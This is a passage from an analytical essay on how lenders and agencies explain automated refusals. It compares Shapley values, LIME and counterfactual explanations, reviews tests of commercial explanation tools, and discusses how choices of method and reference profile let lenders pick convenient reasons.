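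Twenty language models then wrote explanations of a sample of refusals. Some refusals had several reasons. Among explanations of these that stated at least one correct reason in full, 37% cited only facts that the person could have changed without reversing the refusal. The most advanced models did much better, and 92% to 99% of their explanations in these cases were valid. Checking whether the stated reasons were correct did no better than chance at finding the explanations that would fail, because the reasons in them were correct but incomplete. A strong language model did find them when the researchers asked it whether acting on the explanation would work. An agency could ask the same question about its own letters, and could also list every rule the applicant failed.

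Listing every reason for a refusal would not help people who cannot change the facts. Arunkumar V excluded changes that nobody could reasonably ask of an applicant and found that, in the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons left the applicant no practical way to qualify.

Credit models have a similar problem, which Cheon and colleagues call "reasons without recourse". They trained a model on a public credit dataset and explained one of its refusals with SHAP, a widely used feature attribution method. The top four factors were useless to the applicant. Some, such as age, were impossible to change, and changing any of the others alone would not have led to approval. Only monthly income and having multiple credit lines could have reversed the decision on their own, and neither was in the top four.

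Their alternative is to rank factors by a responsiveness score, the share of feasible changes to a factor that would lead to approval. In their simplest example, a model rejects a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor. Cutting the loans to two or none would lead to approval, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans scores two-thirds. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so that factor scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

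This ranking is better for planning but could be worse for contesting a decision. If a model refused someone mainly because of age, a list of responsive factors would leave out age, the factor most worth disputing. Cheon and colleagues also suggest withholding the explanation when nothing the person does could change the result, and alerting developers or regulators instead. The alert is sensible, but a US lender can't withhold the reasons, and a person who has no way to qualify may have the most cause to complain about the model. A lender could send both a list of the main reasons for the decision and a list of responsive factors, clearly labeled.

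The practical effect of this is hard to judge because there seem to be no published figures on how often people who receive an explanation get the decision overturned. Court cases are a poor substitute, since they mostly involve people with unusual persistence or support.

### Judging outcomes instead

Some philosophers conclude that pursuing explanations is a mistake. Taylor argues that an explanation often has to do more than name a factor that made a difference. To judge whether a decision was fair, people may need to know why that factor counted, and it is unclear whether an automated system has such reasons. With complex models, people may not even be able to identify the decisive factors reliably. Taylor also points out that a right to explanation would require far more openness than banks or actuaries have ever had to provide. She would judge systems mainly by their results. If a system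 consistently favors the rich, for example, she thinks that justifies a response whatever the cause.

Buijsman cites London, who argues that medicine has long relied on treatments nobody could fully explain, and that insisting on explainable systems could lead to missed diagnoses. Krishnan, also cited by Buijsman, argues that investigators can detect bias from the distribution of outcomes without understanding the model.

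The CFPB's examinations of credit card lenders support Krishnan's claim. Examiners compared results across groups and found disproportionately negative outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. They then used open-source software to search for other models the lenders could have used. For most of the models they reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. Refusal letters, even accurate ones, could not have revealed this.

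But measuring outcomes achieves little unless someone has the authority to act on them. The CFPB's 2026 rule interprets ECOA as not covering unintentional disparate impact, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) welcomes the rule as bringing enforcement back in line with the statute's text. Whether or not that reading is right, an examiner who found the same disparities today would have a weaker basis under ECOA for telling the lender to look for another model.

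Outcome data also miss some errors. A lender finds out when someone it approved defaults, but it usually doesn't learn whether someone it refused would have repaid. Even when the errors are visible, the totals don't help the individual. A driver whom Uber wrongly accused of fraud gains nothing from knowing that its software is usually right. The family also wouldn't learn from the housing authority's statistics that they needed to deal with the house as well as the savings. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's control over their own lives.

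Buijsman defends explanation by drawing on Vredenburgh, who argues that people need explanations to pursue their goals within a system of rules and to hold others responsible for mistakes. Buijsman adds that a person can accept all the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning, but only if someone discloses it. Decision-makers also need reasons, because an employee who merely followed an opaque system cannot account for its mistake, and the institution may not know what to fix.

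These arguments show why people need good explanations, but not that a legal duty will produce them. In *Lost in Translation*, Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) argue that having to justify a decision can make people decide more carefully, but has no such effect on a model. They think machine-generated explanations do little to help the affected person or improve the decision, but a lot to strengthen the system's authority. If they are right, a stock phrase may lead people to accept a refusal without giving them any way to judge it. The argument is plausible, but the paper is mainly a legal analysis and does not measure how recipients react.

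Buijsman accepts that current methods for explaining opaque models fall short, and proposes changing what the models do. In one of his examples, a health insurer uses an AI system to screen claims. The insurer automatically pays claims that score high enough and sends the rest to employees, who evaluate them without AI assistance and end up paying a sizable portion. Anyone whose claim is refused can get an explanation from the person who refused it.

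This arrangement avoids most of the problems in the Uber case, because the employee has no recommendation to rubber-stamp. The employee's judgment isn't completely independent, since they know the system did not approve the claim. The arrangement also requires a person to examine every potential refusal, which a card issuer with many applications might consider too expensive.

Outcome tests are better for finding discrimination against groups, but individuals need reasons to correct or contest decisions about them. The auto lenders skipped a test they could have run, so their failure does not show that giving reasons is pointless. If a lender runs that test and finds that no method accurately identifies the decisive factors, Taylor's doubt is justified for that model. A lender that still used the model to refuse people would have to describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and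 it could not do so reliably.

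## How the stated reasons for a decision are computed

Before a lender gives reasons in a refusal letter, it has to calculate which inputs drove the model's output for the applicant. But the result depends on several choices that the law leaves to the lender.

With the hypothetical scorecard, the lender only had to subtract the applicant's points for each item from the average. This works because a scorecard adds up its items separately. More complex models have interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. A large credit card balance might count heavily against someone with a short credit history and hardly at all against someone with a long one, so the balance has no fixed point value.

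### Shapley values

A common way to divide a score like this comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley showed how to share a team's winnings among players whose contributions depend on who else is playing.

To explain a refusal using Shapley values, the lender first picks a reference profile to compare the applicant with. It then switches the factors one at a time from the reference values to the applicant's and records how much the score changes at each switch. If the factors interact, these changes depend on the order of the switches, so the lender repeats the process for every possible order. A factor's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that factor is switched, taken over all the orders.

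A formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φ(k) = Σ [ s! × (K − s − 1)! ÷ K! ] × [ f(S + k) − f(S) ]

- φ(k) is the Shapley value of factor k, and K is the number of factors.
- S is any group of factors that leaves out k, and s is the number of factors in it. The sum runs over every such group, including the empty one.
- f(S) is the score of a mixed profile, with the applicant's values for the factors in S and the reference profile's values for the rest. f(S + k) is the score after k has switched as well.

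The second bracket is therefore the change in score from switching k. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the factors in S switch before k does.

The Shapley values always add up to the difference in score between the applicant and the reference profile. The model has to score 1,024 mixed profiles for 10 factors and about a million for 20, which is still practical.

### The Wells Fargo procedure

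In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), Nair, Feng and colleagues propose using this calculation to produce refusal letters. They worked at the US bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure, according to Shanklin and colleagues. The lender groups closely related inputs into factors, so that several measures of late payment become one. It chooses a reference profile that the model would approve and calculates each factor's Shapley value. It then ranks the factors and reports the few that worsened the applicant's score most.

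The procedure measures scores in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. A 50% chance of default has log-odds of 0 and a 10% chance has log-odds of about −2.2, so higher numbers are worse for the applicant.

Nair and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on simulated records of 50,000 credit card customers. Their model uses ten inputs and refuses anyone with more than a 25% chance of default. The reference profile has a 1.6% chance and one refused applicant has a 29.4% chance, so the difference to explain is 3.24 in log-odds. Length of credit history accounts for 1.93 of this and credit inquiries for 1.17. Debt balances and utilization, the share of available credit in use, together add only 0.14. The letter would therefore give two main reasons, a short credit history and the number of inquiries.

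### Factors that matter only in combination

Shanklin and colleagues give a numerical example in which two factors hurt an applicant only in combination. The applicant's short credit history and high utilization together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. The applicant's delinquency (late payments) adds 3 on its own, and recent inquiries add 2.5.

In half of the orders, credit history switches before utilization and changes nothing, because utilization still has the reference profile's value. In the other half, it switches after utilization and adds the full 4. Its Shapley value is the average, 2, and utilization has the same value.

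| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. If the applicant's score were 3.5 above the cutoff, correcting either of these alone would not lead to approval. Lowering utilization would, but the letter would not mention it.

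Ranking the factors by the last column is also flawed, because it counts the joint effect twice. The four numbers add up to 13.5, although the applicant's score is only 9.5 worse than the reference profile's. Shanklin and colleagues also describe the reverse case, in which a model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad. An applicant with both problems would still face the penalty after correcting one of them, so each factor would score zero in the last column, and a letter that used this ranking might not mention the penalty. Shapley values would give each factor half of the penalty.

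Neither ranking is right for every model, and the law does not specify how to treat joint effects. But a lender that calculates Shapley values has already scored every mixed profile it needs for the other ranking. It could produce both with almost no extra computation and look more closely at any refusal where they differ.

### Choosing the reference profile

Nair and colleagues say that lenders commonly choose a reference profile with the best or nearly best value for every input. They consider a percentile such as the median more reasonable, and discuss using the approved profile closest to the applicant. Their procedure works with any of these, but the choice can change the reasons it produces.

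The reference profile in the example was much safer than an applicant needed to be for approval. The cutoff, a 25% chance of default, corresponds to log-odds of −1.10, and the refused applicant's log-odds were −0.88, so the applicant missed approval by 0.22. The Shapley values divide up the difference between the applicant and the reference profile, which was 3.24, almost 15 times as large. They therefore mainly explain why the applicant was not an excellent risk, although an acceptable risk would have been approved. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a reference profile close to the cutoff, since a refusal letter should explain why the lender did not approve the application.

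The choice of comparison profiles affects the explanation even when all the profiles are close to the cutoff. Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov tested this in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026). They used five simulated sets of credit records and explained the refusals of 400 applicants in each. They compared each applicant with two groups drawn from people who had only just passed: 50 chosen at random, and the 50 whom the model treated as most similar to the applicant.

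Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of the applicants. Because the data were simulated, Sudjianto and Burakov knew the true formula for default risk. When they replaced the trained model with this formula and kept the comparison group the same, the leading reason changed for only about 7%. In this simulation, the choice of comparison group affected the letter far more than the model's errors did.

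One applicant was using 53% of a credit limit of about $31,000 and had an account that was at least 90 days late. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the difference in log-odds, depending on the comparison group.

| Factor | Random group | Similar group |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit (balance, limit and utilization) | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Length of credit history | 0.40 | 0.00 |
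| Inquiries and new accounts | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Installment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public record, such as a bankruptcy | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total difference | 1.76 | 1.75 |

People in the random group were also using 53% of their credit on average, so utilization did not set the applicant apart. But only about half of them had ever been late. Everyone in the similar group had been late, and they were using only 27% of their credit. The applicant would be told that the main problem was late payment if compared with the random group, and revolving credit if compared with the similar group. Each statement would accurately describe how the applicant differed from that group. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the change was unusually large.

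The random group also produces a misleading second reason, length of credit history. The applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, and the researchers had built the simulation so that a long history raised the risk for people with high utilization. An applicant who read "length of credit history" in a notice would probably assume that 24 years was too short.

Comparing the applicant with similar people who passed seems more helpful to someone who wants to qualify, because it shows what those people did better despite the same late payments. The random group is closer to the CFPB's suggested comparison with applicants at or slightly above the passing score. A lender that tried both comparisons could send whichever reasons were more convenient without stating anything false. To prevent this, the lender would have to choose the comparison group before seeing the results and record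 the choice.

### Inputs that overlap

Credit models often contain several inputs that measure nearly the same thing. This affects the ranking, as another refused applicant in Nair and colleagues' example shows. This applicant had an 85.8% chance of default and several late payments. When the researchers treated the ten inputs separately, the four largest contributions were:

- accounts at least 30 days late in the past year: 1.85
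- total amount past due: 1.71
- length of credit history: 1.57
- late accounts in the past six months: 0.98

A letter listing four reasons would have mentioned late payment three times. After the researchers grouped the inputs into five factors, only late payment, which contributed 4.48, and length of credit history, which contributed 1.79, counted against the applicant.

Overlap can also keep a real reason out of the letter. If six similar inputs share a contribution of 3 equally, each gets 0.5, and four unrelated inputs that each contribute 1 would all rank above them. A lender can't reliably fix this by adding up the contributions afterward. In the example with three measures of late payment, their contributions add up to 4.55, but the group's contribution is 4.48. The lender has to form the groups first and then switch all the inputs in a group together.

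Switching overlapping inputs separately also creates profiles that no real person could have. Utilization is balance divided by credit limit, so if the calculation takes the balance from the applicant but the limit and utilization from the reference profile, the three numbers are inconsistent. The model was not trained on such cases, so its score may be meaningless, but it is still included in the average. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by always switching the three together. But the result then applies to revolving credit as a whole, and the lender must do more work to tell whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

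Someone has to decide which inputs to group together, and a lender could hide an unusual input in a large group with a vague name.

### Local approximations

LIME, the method in Babic and colleagues' example of Steve's loan, makes up cases similar to the applicant and has the model score them. It then fits a linear formula to those scores, giving more weight to the cases closest to the applicant. It does not need a reference profile.

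Even a formula that is accurate near the applicant may not explain a refusal. Nair and colleagues point out that LIME does not work for this purpose when the applicant is far from the approved cases and a linear formula fits poorly over that distance. For example, knowing what happens if debts fall slightly for the applicant with an 85.8% chance of default may not help much in working out what would bring that chance down to 25%. LIME reports how closely the linear formula matches the model, so a lender can identify the cases in which the explanation is unreliable.

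### Counterfactual explanations and their assumptions

To produce a counterfactual explanation, software searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have led to approval. The lender might then write, "Had you earned $5,000 more, we would have approved your request."

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that advice on how to get a different decision depends on assumptions that its advocates rarely defend. One is that a person can act to change each input without affecting the others. An applicant told they need a higher income might take a better-paid job. But if time with the same employer also counts in the model, the new job could lead to another refusal. The explanation would have been true, but it would have omitted the need to stay with the same employer. An applicant who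 waited for a raise would improve both inputs and might need less extra income than the lender had said.

The search also has to compare changes of different kinds to find the smallest. Researchers usually do this by scaling each input according to how much it varies in the training data. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the same job, and a competitor for which the figure is $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either lender by earning $8,000 more or staying in their job another year. The first lender would tell them to stay, because $8,000 counts as 1.6 years. The second would tell them to earn more, because $8,000 counts as 0.8 years.

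Neither scale measures how hard the change would be for this applicant. Someone who can work more hours might easily earn an extra $8,000, while someone who cares for a relative might find it impossible. People also have goals that the lender doesn't know about. Someone about to change jobs for better health insurance would be unwise to keep their current job just to get a loan.

Other assumptions concern the model. If it favors people who have been in their job for two to four years over those with longer tenure, an applicant who waits too long could end up worse off. Barocas and colleagues also report a proposal by Wachter and others that the law should treat a counterfactual as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the change gets the loan even if the lender has since retrained the model. Lenders also set interest rates, so a counterfactual has to describe how to qualify for a particular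 rate. A lender could describe how to get the loan that is most profitable to it without mentioning that the applicant could qualify for a cheaper one.

A lender could offer several counterfactuals, or a simulator in which applicants try out changes. Applicants know their own circumstances, so this would account for many of the differences between them. But every answer reveals a little more of the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

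### How well commercial tools perform

Many lenders could buy or download a tool for explaining decisions instead of building their own. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) reports the main public test of such tools. Blattner and Spiess, then at Stanford, worked with FinRegLab, a nonprofit that studies financial technology, and trained four models on real US credit records from 2009 to 2017. Two were fairly simple, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The other two, a large neural network and a set of decision trees built with XGBoost, used hundreds of inputs.

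The researchers then selected 3,000 credit card applicants whom the XGBoost model would have refused because it predicted more than a 10% chance of default. Five companies used their tools to name four inputs that drove each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four versions of free tools. Six of the nine tools used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by averaging over many records instead of using a single reference profile. The other three used LIME.

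No one knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers tested the answers indirectly. In one test, they looked for another applicant who closely matched the refused person on the four named inputs and checked whether the model would approve that applicant. A high approval rate would suggest that something other than the four inputs had caused the refusal. In the other test, they changed the four inputs, in the applicant's favor where possible, and checked whether the refusal became an approval. They compared the results with those for four inputs chosen at random.

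The table gives average results for the complex models. The SHAP row covers the four tools limited to inputs that had counted against the applicant. The last column shows how many of the four inputs were the same for two tools of the same type.

| Method | Matching applicants approved | Refusals reversed | Inputs in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP (harmful inputs only) | 4% | 13% | 1.8 |
| LIME | 28% | 3% | 0.3 |
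| Random inputs | 33% | 2% | not reported |

The best tools clearly did better than chance on these models, while LIME did only slightly better. LIME did better on the logistic regression, which approved 18% of the matches, compared with 27% for random inputs. Its poor results on complex models matter more, because those are the models for which lenders most need an explanation tool.

The two remaining SHAP tools performed much worse than the other four tools on the complex models. They ranked inputs by the size of their effect in either direction, so an input that strongly helped an applicant could rank among the supposed reasons for refusing them. A lender could make this mistake by choosing one wrong setting in otherwise good software.

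The two tests catch different errors. An input that the model ignores could pass the matching test if it is closely correlated with one that the model uses, because people who match on one will tend to match on the other. It would fail the second test, because changing it would not affect the score. The four better SHAP tools also did well on the second test. Changing the inputs they identified always lowered the predicted risk more than changing the inputs most closely correlated with those. For the LIME tools, this was true only 56% of the time.

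The low reversal rate means that four accurate reasons can leave out most of what led to a refusal. It does not necessarily mean the tools are flawed. When a model uses hundreds of inputs, even the four most important may have little effect, and some of the applicants were far from the cutoff.

Even the four better SHAP tools agreed on fewer than half of the inputs, or 1.8 out of four. Some of this disagreement would disappear in a letter, because one tool might name payments 30 days late and another payments 60 days late, which a letter could give as the same reason. Sorting the inputs into broader categories, such as loan balance or severe delinquency, raised agreement to about 2.3 out of four. An applicant would still often receive at least one different reason if the lender switched to another good tool.

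The companies also tried to find changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. For the logistic regression, their suggestions would have led to approval 80% of the time, with an average of eight changes per person. The rate was 36% with 62 changes for the XGBoost model, and 27% with 137 changes for the large neural network. One tool could get 98% of applicants approved by the XGBoost model, but only with an average of 235 changes each. Another could get every applicant approved by the logistic regression with four changes each, but about half of these changes were larger than any one-year change in the researchers' data. These results support Barocas and colleagues' doubts about whether the changes in a counterfactual are feasible.

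The study's tests can show that one tool is better than another or better than chance, but not that the tool found the most important inputs. The credit bureau that supplied the data required the researchers to hide the names of some inputs, so they could not test how lenders translate inputs into the phrases in a letter.

There seems to be no later public test of commercial tools on credit models. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) came out of discussions with banks. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation fills one of the gaps, because they knew the true formula for default risk. When they used the same comparison group for both, the trained model and the true formula gave the same leading reason for 93% of refused applicants. This result is encouraging, but their simulated model had only six groups of inputs and they ran the calculation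 themselves, so it is weak evidence of how a commercial tool would perform on a model with a thousand inputs.

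## Why conflicting explanations of one decision can all pass

When two tools give different reasons for the same refusal, testing both explanations may not show the lender which is more faithful and therefore which to send. The tests can conflict too, as they did for the letter that mentioned only a bankruptcy.

### Three measures of faithfulness

Shanklin and colleagues compare three existing measures. All of them use a score, s, that rises with the model's support for the decision. For a refusal, s could be the log-odds of default.

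- Infidelity = average of (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²
- Sufficiency = s(x) − s(only R)
- Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(without R)

Infidelity applies to feature attributions. The applicant's data is x, a change to that data is I, and the list of attributions is φ. The explanation's predicted change in score is φ · I, the sum of each attribution times the change in its input. The square brackets contain the actual change in score. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes over many values of I, so lower values are better.

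The other two measures apply to a list of named factors, R. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when the tester keeps the applicant's values for the named factors and replaces all the others with values from a reference profile. A small fall means the named factors are nearly enough to produce the result, so a low value is good here too. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the tester replaces only the named factors. A large fall means the result depended on them, so a high value is good.

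Shanklin and colleagues use an example with four factors, here called A, B, C and D, to prove that any two of these measures can conflict. The score depends on which factors have the applicant's values.

| Factors with the applicant's values | Score |
|---|---|
| All four | 20 |
| A and B | 1 |
| A and D | 5 |
| B and C | 7 |
| C and D | 6 |

An explanation that names B and C has a sufficiency of 20 − 7 = 13, and one that names C and D has a sufficiency of 20 − 6 = 14. Replacing B and C leaves A and D, so the first explanation has a comprehensiveness of 20 − 5 = 15. Replacing C and D leaves A and B, so the second has a comprehensiveness of 20 − 1 = 19. Lower sufficiency scores and higher comprehensiveness scores are better, so the first explanation is better on sufficiency and the second is better on comprehensiveness.

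A third explanation scores best on infidelity. Replacing A alone lowers the score by 12, and replacing B, C or D alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. A feature attribution that assigns these numbers to the factors has an infidelity of zero if the tester replaces one factor at a time. Its top two factors are A and B, but naming those two gives the worst sufficiency (19) and comprehensiveness (14) of the three explanations.

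The model in this example is fairly ordinary, since the score never falls when another factor takes the applicant's value. The measures conflict because the factors work in combination. A has a large effect on the score when the other three are present, but A and B alone barely raise it.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in a common mathematical form and found that the measures rest on different assumptions about what an explanation claims. They think the explanation's purpose should determine which claim to test. Comprehensiveness seems to suit refusal letters better. If the score stays high after the tester replaces the named factors, the letter has probably left out a principal reason, which US rules forbid. Sufficiency might suit a court that only wants to know whether the stated reasons were enough for a refusal.

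### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. In most conflicts, the methods chose different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One participant had seen a bankruptcy count toward a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

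The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One dataset came from COMPAS, a US tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. They trained a neural network to predict from seven features whether a defendant's COMPAS score was high or low. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for multiple defendants, so features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods disagreed more on German Credit, a public dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features.

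Explanation methods sometimes agreed well. When LIME and SHAP were used to explain how a model classified photographs, their rankings of image regions had a correlation of 0.90.

In an online study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations from the COMPAS model and said which they would rely on if the two differed. They chose SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it, and a method called Gradient×Input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and about a third were that the explanation matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition favors plausible explanations over faithful ones, so if a model had learned a strange pattern, people who chose this way would discard the explanation that revealed it.

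Fourteen of the participants said they ran into such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested other metrics, such as measures of fidelity. The group is very small, but the answers are consistent with the interviews.

Later studies suggest that some parts of an explanation are more stable than others. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on credit-risk data. Across the whole dataset, the two methods shared eight of their ten most important features but ranked them differently. Home ownership was first for LIME but eleventh for SHAP. The order matters because a US letter refusing credit usually lists no more than about four reasons.

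Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found that the ranking of features can stay stable even when their attributions change. Patel kept the model fixed and grouped people's ages into bands. Depending on the setup, SHAP's attribution changed greatly in between 45% and 94% of cases while the predicted class stayed the same. The top three features typically stayed the same too, so a letter listing only the main reasons would usually not have changed.

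Disagreement between LIME and SHAP does not prove that either method is wrong, because they compute different quantities. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such methods should not be expected to agree, and recommends checking whether two methods use the same score, features and reference data before drawing any conclusion from a conflict. This is useful to a data scientist, but an applicant whose letter says "income" doesn't know which quantity the lender calculated.

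*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them. The lender would then not have to choose between explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong, so it would still have to test the explanation against the model.

### What the impossibility theorem shows

Even a lender that uses one method consistently can draw false conclusions from it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a result about methods, such as SHAP, that are "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if its attributions always add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output for the reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects, each feature gets the attribution it would have had on its own.

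A hypothetical model predicts an applicant's chance of default from income alone. The applicant earns $40,000 and has a 30% predicted chance of default, while the reference profile earns $80,000 and has a 10% chance. A complete method has to attribute the 20-percentage-point difference to income, however predicted risk changes between those two incomes. In one version of the model, the risk falls steadily as income rises. In another, it rises until income reaches $50,000 and then falls. Earning an extra $5,000 would lower the applicant's predicted risk in the first version and raise it in the second, but the attribution is the same in both.

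The theorem extends this to models with many features. Take any two ways in which the output could respond to a small change in one feature, such as rising and falling. For each of them, there is a model that responds in that way, and both models give the feature the same attribution. Someone who sees only the attribution therefore has no reliable way to tell which model they are dealing with. For any rule they might use, the theorem says:

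specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of classifying a model correctly across all models of the first kind. Sensitivity is the lowest such chance across all models of the second kind. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the attribution can achieve a better trade-off between them than random guessing.

The proof assumes that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that the reference data include values outside the range being studied. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to combine any behavior near the applicant with very different behavior elsewhere. Neural networks of a reasonable size are this flexible. Most attribution methods correctly identify the effect of each feature in linear models, which are not.

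The theorem doesn't show that SHAP's attributions are false. They do divide up a difference between scores, but this is different from predicting the effect of a small change. The theorem is also a worst-case result. A lender that built its model so that risk never rises with income could rule out the second version in the example above.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real models, training neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. In one test, they moved a single feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution predicted if the output would rise or fall. SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets but also failed in many cases.

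Bilodeau and colleagues tested small changes to one input, while Blattner and Spiess tested whether four named inputs together accounted for a refusal. This difference may explain why these results seem to conflict with Blattner and Spiess's test of commercial tools, in which SHAP clearly beat LIME. A lender that chose SHAP for its refusal letters because of that test should not assume that it is also good for advising applicants about small improvements.

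Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about small changes by running the model repeatedly on altered versions of the case. They prove that this works if there is a limit to how steeply the output can change. In one example, about 20,000 runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in ten features can move the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. A single feature would need only about five runs by their formula. The guarantee doesn't cover models whose output jumps, such as decision trees, but a lender interested in one input could try every plausible value.

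### Opposed interests

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that a lender can exploit the lack of a single correct explanation. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan has an incentive to give one that is hard to contest, because the applicant may use it to challenge the decision.

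Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model has no unique true reason for a decision, because there is no single mathematical way to measure how much each feature contributed. The bank has to choose an explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. It could defend many different choices, and therefore many different explanations. On the German Credit data, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. On a medical dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases.

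They conclude that the bank can pick the explanation that suits it, and that an outsider would struggle to show that this explanation was wrong. Companies can also deliberately produce misleading explanations.

The choice of model matters most when inputs overlap. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of overlapping inputs can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) at once. Suppose two inputs carry almost the same information, and two equally accurate models each rely mainly on a different one. A faithful ranking has to put a different input first for each model, so it can't be stable, because a stable ranking would be the same for both.

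*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) uses the term "Explanation Lottery" for cases in which models make the same prediction but rank the reasons for it very differently. A loan applicant needs an explanation of the model that refused them, and that explanation can be faithful even if another model would have refused them for other reasons. But the reasons might change when the lender retrains its model, and a lender could choose between two equally accurate models partly based on the reasons they produce.

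Explanations do not always conflict. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME gave the same top feature for all 27 comparable models in almost every case on a simple wine-quality dataset. SHAP's results varied more between models, so LIME may have missed some real differences.

The argument about opposed interests is plausible for credit, but it shows only that lenders could choose the explanation that suits them. There seems to be no public evidence of how often they compare several explanations before choosing one. A lender that sends many letters probably uses the same software for all of them, which makes it harder to choose reasons case by case.

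Once a lender specifies what its explanation claims and which reference profile it uses, the explanation is either accurate or not, and a test can show when it is wrong. The claim that no true reason exists is therefore too strong. Bordt and colleagues themselves accept that tests can exclude unreasonable methods. LIME, for instance, performed poorly on the complex models in Blattner and Spiess's study, so a lender with such a model couldn't treat LIME as just another defensible option.

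### Fixing the method in advance

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking as disclosing one explanation while withholding others that are better by an agreed criterion. By this definition, nobody can accuse a lender of cherry-picking without an agreed criterion. One remedy is therefore to make the lender commit to a method, a reference profile and a way of grouping factors before it sees any results.

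Shanklin and colleagues would also require the lender to justify these choices by the notice's form, governing rules and purposes. Where these do not settle a choice, such as how to rank factors that matter only in combination, the lender would have to choose openly and give its reasons.

Committing to a method in advance would prevent a lender from choosing reasons applicant by applicant. The lender could still pick a method that tends to produce harmless-looking reasons across all applicants. The CFPB's comments do not require any particular method, so a regulator that wanted to prevent this would have to set one or approve each lender's choice.

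A fixed rule for choosing the comparison group can also produce changing results. Sudjianto and Burakov drew their comparison applicants from a band of scores just above the cutoff, and they note that recalibrating the model can change who falls within it. The lender would therefore need to record the group as well as the rule. They also warn that attributions can add up exactly to the difference in scores even if the comparison group is inappropriate. An auditor who checked only the arithmetic would miss the choice of comparison group, which affected the leading reason most in their simulation.

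### Letting an outsider compute the explanation

An outside examiner would have less reason to favor convenient explanations. Bordt and colleagues argue that such an examiner should ignore the lender's explanations altogether. Even checking whether the explanations relate to the model requires being able to run it, and an examiner who can run the model can test it directly, for example by comparing its decisions for different groups on data the examiner chose.

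With access to the source code and training data, an examiner could check that the lender had used its explanation software properly. But if several settings were reasonable, the examiner would still have no grounds for calling the lender's choice among them wrong.

Direct testing suits a regulator looking for discrimination, but an applicant still needs the reasons for one refusal. The examiner could compute those reasons, or check a sample of the lender's letters against the model. Like the lender, the examiner would have to choose a method and a reference profile, but would not have the same stake in the answer. That advantage depends on who pays the examiner, since a company that sells explanation tools to lenders also has an interest in keeping them happy.

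### Using an interpretable model

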